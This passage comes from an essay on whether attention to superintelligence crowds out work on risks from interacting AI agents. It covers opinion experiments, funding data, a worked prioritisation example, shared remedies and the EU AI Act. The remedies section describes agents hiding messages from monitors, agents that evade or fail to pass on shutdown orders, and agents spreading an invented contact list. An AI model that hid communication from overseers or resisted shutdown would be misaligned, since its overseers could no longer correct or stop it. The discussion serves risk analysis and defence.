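The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point drop in May, which is less than 5% of the scale's range. It narrowly missed significance after the correction and didn't recur in June. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would be expected to pass an uncorrected test at the usual 5% level by chance.

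The June experiment's published p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4 for the change in perceived impact. Attention to superintelligence could therefore distract slightly from other risks, but an effect as large as the drop in May is unlikely.

These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about other harms. In every group, people considered AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

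But the experiments didn't measure concern about interacting AI systems. The immediate harms they covered, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, already worry many people. Reading five headlines might not reduce that concern, but it could still reduce concern about a less familiar danger.

The participants also didn't have to choose between risks when rating them. Someone can give every risk nine out of ten, whereas a minister who spends money on one risk has less for the others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the results don't show how institutions set their agendas and divide funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The participants had also already lived through a year of news about AI and extinction. The experiments measured the effect of five more headlines, so they can't show how the whole debate had affected public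 opinion by then.

### Legislation, searches and grants

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, consider institutions as well as opinion. They restate the distraction argument as a claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

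They find little evidence that worry about extinction drove investment in AI. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this, and it also explains why more people began to worry about extinction. Technology executives are prominent in the debate because they have money and power. Tobacco and energy executives were prominent in earlier debates for the same reason, though they usually played risks down.

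Politicians also continued to legislate on present harms. California's governor signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes, but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of his reasons was that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Critics may not see them as neutral, since one of them, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.

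Much of their evidence comes from an earlier review of public data, whose author works in AI governance and is closer to those who worry about existential risk. The review covers the period after spring 2023, when an open letter calling for a pause, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and a statement on extinction put existential risk in the news. President Biden's executive order on AI that October still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November is better evidence for the critics, because three of its four roundtables on risks were related to existential risk.

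Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose over the same period. In an analysis that adjusted for general interest in AI, searches for existential risk had no clear effect on searches for most related topics. They were associated with fewer searches for copyright but more for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Prominent critics who focus on present harms also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.

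Grants show no decline either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year, compared with $114,000 a year under a 2021 grant. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms but did not say over how many years.

These figures make a sudden collapse in support for other AI concerns implausible. Crowding out is still possible, because interest in AI was rising so quickly that work on present harms could have grown and still received less money than it otherwise would have. None of the figures measures attention to interacting systems, and all are from 2023 or earlier.

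### Whether the risks share causes

In the TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) replied to the critics. They had helped write the 2023 statement on extinction and collect signatures for it. They argued that present harms and the danger of extinction have the same root causes, so people need not choose which to address.

One cause is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. Brauner and Chan describe a health system's algorithm meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It measured need by past spending, so it discriminated against Black patients, on whom less had been spent. The other cause is competition, which pushes companies to release systems before testing them properly. Brauner and Chan propose public oversight of computing power, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more public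 money for research outside the industry.

This reply is less convincing for risks from interacting systems. Better methods of making a system follow its instructions might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But neither those methods nor an audit of one firm's trading program would have done much about the Flash Crash. Competition does contribute to both kinds of risk, since a firm in a hurry has little time to test its own system, and even less to test how that system behaves with other firms' systems.

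### How to test for crowding out

The document count shows that AI policy rarely addresses multi-agent risks, and the experiments refute the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop worrying about bias or jobs. No study seems to have tested whether concern about superintelligence has diverted researchers, money or legislation from multi-agent risks. Hammond and colleagues' explanation, that advanced multi-agent systems were rare until recently, fits the document count at least as well as crowding out does.

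Researchers could test whether attention to superintelligence crowds out work on interacting AI systems by comparing similar universities. Suppose that some universities opened a centre for research on superintelligence in 2023 and others did not, and that each group had been publishing about 100 papers a year on interacting systems. If the number rose to 130 at the universities with a new centre and to 160 at the others, the centres may have reduced output on the subject by 30 papers a year, even though it grew in both groups. The comparison would be fair only if the two groups' output had been growing at the same rate before 2023.

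The result could also be the opposite, with more papers on interaction at the universities that had opened a centre. People who worry about superintelligence sometimes write about interaction too, as Bostrom did in 2014 when he discussed the Flash Crash.

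## How research effort should be divided

People who choose between causes often compare them by scale, neglectedness and solvability, which many writers call tractability. The method began at Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a charity that gives careers advice, turns it into a calculation with three parts:

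- **Scale:** how much good it would do to solve the whole problem.
- **Solvability:** what fraction of the problem would disappear if people doubled the effort they now put into it.
- **Neglectedness:** how much one more person adds to that effort, as a proportion. If 100 people work on a problem, one more adds 1%, but if 10,000 do, one more adds only 0.01%.

Multiplying the three factors gives the amount of good that one extra person does. A huge risk can therefore be a poor choice for the next researcher if thousands of people already work on it, or if nobody knows how to reduce it. Ageing contributes to almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, and few institutes study how to prevent it, but many scientists think the problem is extremely hard. Mass immunisation of children works very well, but governments and large foundations already pay for it.

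80,000 Hours warns that the way people define problems can decide which one looks more pressing. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of it. Collusion between different companies' AI agents might likewise look more pressing than superintelligence simply because it is a narrower topic.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that over the next 30 years there is a 50% chance of an interaction failure that kills a million people, after which society recovers. There is also a 0.1% chance that a superintelligence kills all 8 billion people. A hundred researchers work on the first risk, and doubling their number would cut it by 20%. A thousand work on the second, and doubling their number would cut it by 2%.

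The expected number of deaths is 500,000 from interaction and 8 million from superintelligence. One more researcher on interaction saves about 500,000 × 20% / 100 = 1,000 lives, and one more on superintelligence saves about 8,000,000 × 2% / 1,000 = 160. The next researcher therefore saves about six times as many lives by working on interaction, even though superintelligence is expected to cause 16 times as many deaths.

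Changing the assumptions can reverse this ranking:

| Change to the example | Lives saved by the next researcher on interaction | Lives saved by the next researcher on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 160 |
| Both risks have 1,000 researchers | 100 | 160 |
| The interaction failure kills 10,000 people | 10 | 160 |
| The chance of the superintelligence disaster is 5% | 1,000 | 8,000 |
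| The chance is 5%, but doubling research cuts it by only 0.2% | 1,000 | 800 |
| A trillion future lives also count, each at 10% of a present life | 1,000 | 2,160 |
| Future lives count at 10%, but doubling research cuts the risk by only 0.2% | 1,000 | 216 |

Only the superintelligence column includes future lives, because a society that recovers can still have descendants. If each of the trillion future lives counted as much as a present life, superintelligence would rank first whenever its probability was above about 0.005%. No study could determine whether the probability is above that. 80,000 Hours gives great weight to future generations, but says that people with other values can use the method with a different measure of scale.

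The example favors research on interaction by assuming a million deaths, which is far worse than anything in the recorded cases. Uncertainty about the probability doesn't favor that research. Someone who thought 0.1% and 5% equally likely to be right would use the average, 2.55%, and the next researcher on superintelligence would then save about 4,080 lives.

The next researcher may also do the most good in one area even if most researchers should work in the other. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns probably diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of effort does about the same amount of good. On that assumption, about 423 of the 1,100 researchers in the original example should work on interaction and 677 on superintelligence. More than 300 people should therefore move to interaction, but most should still work on superintelligence. If the chance of the superintelligence disaster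 is 5%, only about 14 should work on interaction.

Partial progress on a problem may not reduce the risk proportionally. A method that controls a superintelligence nearly all the time could be worth little if a single failure is fatal. 80,000 Hours says it is "pretty sure" that its own ranking of global problems is wrong in some ways.

### The case for putting superintelligence first

The risk from a single superintelligence is large even at a low probability because the harm would be permanent, and people may not get a second attempt. After the Flash Crash, by contrast, regulators could spend years improving trading halts because the market survived.

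Research also takes time. If a reliable method of control takes 15 years to develop and a dangerous system arrives in 10, research that starts today will finish five years too late, and waiting for a clear warning would delay it further. Research on interacting systems needs less of a head start, provided society can recover from the first serious failure.

The best objection is that nobody can test a method of control on a superintelligence that doesn't exist. Researchers might spend years on methods that fail if one is built. In the table, if this research achieves a tenth as much, research on interaction comes first, even with a 5% risk.

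Present systems provide some feedback on whether control methods work. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could measure how much various safeguards reduced its models' tendency to attack. Such measurements make it hard to argue that research on control achieves nothing, but they cover only agents that people can still shut down.

### The case for putting interaction first

Interaction failures are already happening, so researchers can find out whether a remedy works. For example, real market events tested US circuit breakers in 2015 and 2020, with different results. The field also seems small, so the best opportunities may still be open.

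However, many engineers and regulators already reduce these risks without calling themselves AI safety researchers. 80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort and notes that it can be substantial. For example, AWS had its own reasons to repair the fault behind its 2025 outage, even without a research grant. If others are already finding the obvious solutions, doubling the number of specialists might cut the risk by much less than the 20% in the example.

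This objection is weaker where the people who could solve a problem have no incentive to, or can't solve it alone. The Gradient Institute's August 2026 report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes that collusion usually benefits the companies whose agents collude, while customers pay for it. When agents from several companies interact, no company can see the whole system. New researchers would probably add most by working on these problems, and least by working on faults that one company is already paying to fix.

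### Work that reduces both risks

Some research would help whichever risk is greater. Suppose a researcher on a shared problem does half as much good against each risk as a specialist in it. In the original example, the shared researcher saves 500 + 80 = 580 lives, compared with 160 for a specialist who wrongly chose superintelligence. If the chance of the superintelligence disaster is 5%, the shared researcher saves 4,500, compared with 1,000 for a specialist who wrongly chose interaction. A specialist who chose correctly would save more in both cases, but shared work avoids the larger loss from choosing wrongly.

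The Department of Industry, Science and Resources report is a good source of such work because it identifies who could put each control in place. It distinguishes three settings, in which agents all belong to one organisation, come from several organisations that have agreed on common rules, or meet on the open internet with no common authority. An organisation can do most of what is necessary in the first setting but much less in the last.

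**Monitoring groups of agents.** A marketplace could watch for prices that rise together across supposedly independent sellers, a pattern that no single seller's records would show. Similar monitoring might reveal a dangerous system gathering computing power through many accounts. But agents may learn to hide their communication if training rewards them for looking innocent, so the report advises developers to keep monitors' scores out of training. It also suggests using software to reword the messages between agents. This blocks many hidden signals but not all, and a superintelligence might find the ones that get through.

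**Identifying agents and their owners.** Every running copy of an agent would have its own identifier, linked to a person responsible for what it does. Without this, one person or system can pose as many. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 each. Agents controlled by the same person can build a false reputation by recommending one another. Identifiers would also make it harder for an escaped system to pose as thousands of unrelated customers, as long as banks and cloud companies refused to deal with unidentified agents. No widely trusted body yet issues such identifiers on the open internet.

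**Testing whole systems.** Testers start with a few agents that can take a few actions, and add more as they gain confidence. They also introduce faults, such as a missing agent, a corrupted message or a long delay like the one that triggered the AWS outage. They can test human supervisors the same way, by slipping known errors into the decisions they approve and counting how many they catch. Companies whose agents meet in a shared market would need a joint test environment, because none of them can accurately imitate the others' agents. A test can prove that a superintelligence has an ability, but can't prove that the ability is absent if the system has reason to hide it.

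Public incident databases mostly record harm that people already know about. Companies are reluctant to publicise the failures they catch internally, although other developers would often learn the most from those. Better reporting would help engineers find faults that several companies share, and would reveal the early signs of misbehaviour that Carlsmith expects before any serious loss of control.

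**Halting activity.** Stopping one agent may not stop the others it has launched. If an agent launches three more, and each new agent does the same for a total of five rounds, switching off the first would leave 363 running. The report recommends "recursive shutdown", in which each agent passes the order on to those it launched, along with time limits and caps on the number of agents and the resources they can use. In a shared market, automatic limits could slow trading before stopping it, and the report says the exact triggers should be secret so that agents can't plan around them.

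Nobody can yet halt agents across many platforms at once, and it is unclear whether a company that tried would be legally protected from customers who lost money. A superintelligence that wanted to keep running would also not pass on an order to stop. Limits that the computing provider enforces from outside would be more useful against it, but only while it stayed on that provider's machines. According to the report, agents that copy themselves and evade shutdown are at the limit of what the organisations using them can handle.

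### Where the remedies conflict

The clearest conflict is over how many AI models there should be. A regulator can inspect three models more thoroughly than 300, and fewer companies have to protect a dangerous model from theft. But if every bank and power company depends on those three, one flaw can affect many of them at once.

Suppose that each model has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year, and that the failures are independent. If society can cope unless every model fails, going from one model to ten different ones reduces the yearly risk of disaster from 1% to almost nothing. But if a single failure is enough for disaster, as when one superintelligence escapes, the same change raises the risk to about 9.6%.

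Different models also share weaknesses. A study of more than 350 language models, cited in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources report, found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they chose wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would agree a third of the time.

Using models from several companies may also fail to stop an error from spreading. In AI Village, a public experiment in which models from different companies work together, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A label showing which agent had made the file, and on what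 evidence, might have helped more than adding another company's model.

One compromise would be to restrict who can build the most powerful models while encouraging variety among the weaker ones that run everyday services. This would work only if the weaker models were independent, but many of them may be adapted from the same few powerful ones. Kohli found that varying clients' selling rules gave some of the benefit of diversity without adding more models.

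Other remedies conflict too. Shared records help investigators trace a failure from one company to the next, but they can also spread private information. Companies can reduce this risk by sharing only the details an investigator needs. Requiring a delay before each transaction gives people time to step in, but it would also slow an automated defence against an attack. The delay could apply to large purchases but not to security systems.

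### What EU law means by systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but differently from finance. In the Act, it means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models, one that could seriously affect the EU market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that could spread widely as other businesses build on the model. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate models below this threshold, for example because they have very many users.

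The developer of such a model has to test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties suit the risk from a single powerful system fairly well, since they apply to the company that builds it. They would also help with some correlated failures, because a flaw in a widely used model could affect everything built on it.

The definition fits risks from interaction much less well. Twenty different models that each used 10²⁴ operations would all be below the threshold, even if together they set prices throughout a market. The trading programs of 2010 would be far below it. Even when agents run on a model above the threshold, the danger may come from instructions that the developer never sees, such as a bank's rule to sell after a 15% loss.

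A code of practice published in July 2025 partly fills this gap by listing a model's tendency to collude or clash with other AI systems among the possible sources of systemic risk. But the code is voluntary, and this part applies only to developers of models classed as posing systemic risk.

Other parts of the Act cover AI systems by their use, including some that manage critical infrastructure. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, 2026) discuss guidelines on reporting serious incidents in such settings, which they expected to take effect in August 2026. But in late July an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Reporting is also harder when several systems cause an incident together, because each company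 may examine its own systems and find nothing wrong.

Legal researchers have begun to work on these problems. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, say that lawmakers did not write the Act with agents in mind. They group the problems under performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight, with no separate heading for interaction. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) includes one interaction problem, how to keep a chain of actions transparent when several parties take part. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, looks for ways to apply the existing Act to groups of agents, and treats miscoordination, conflict and collusion as fundamentally different from the risks of a single system.

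The legal definition can influence research because companies have to pay for the tests the law requires. The Act gives a developer a strong reason to study its own largest model, but much less reason to study how that model behaves alongside a competitor's. Lowering the computing threshold would bring more models under the Act but would not make anyone responsible for testing them together.
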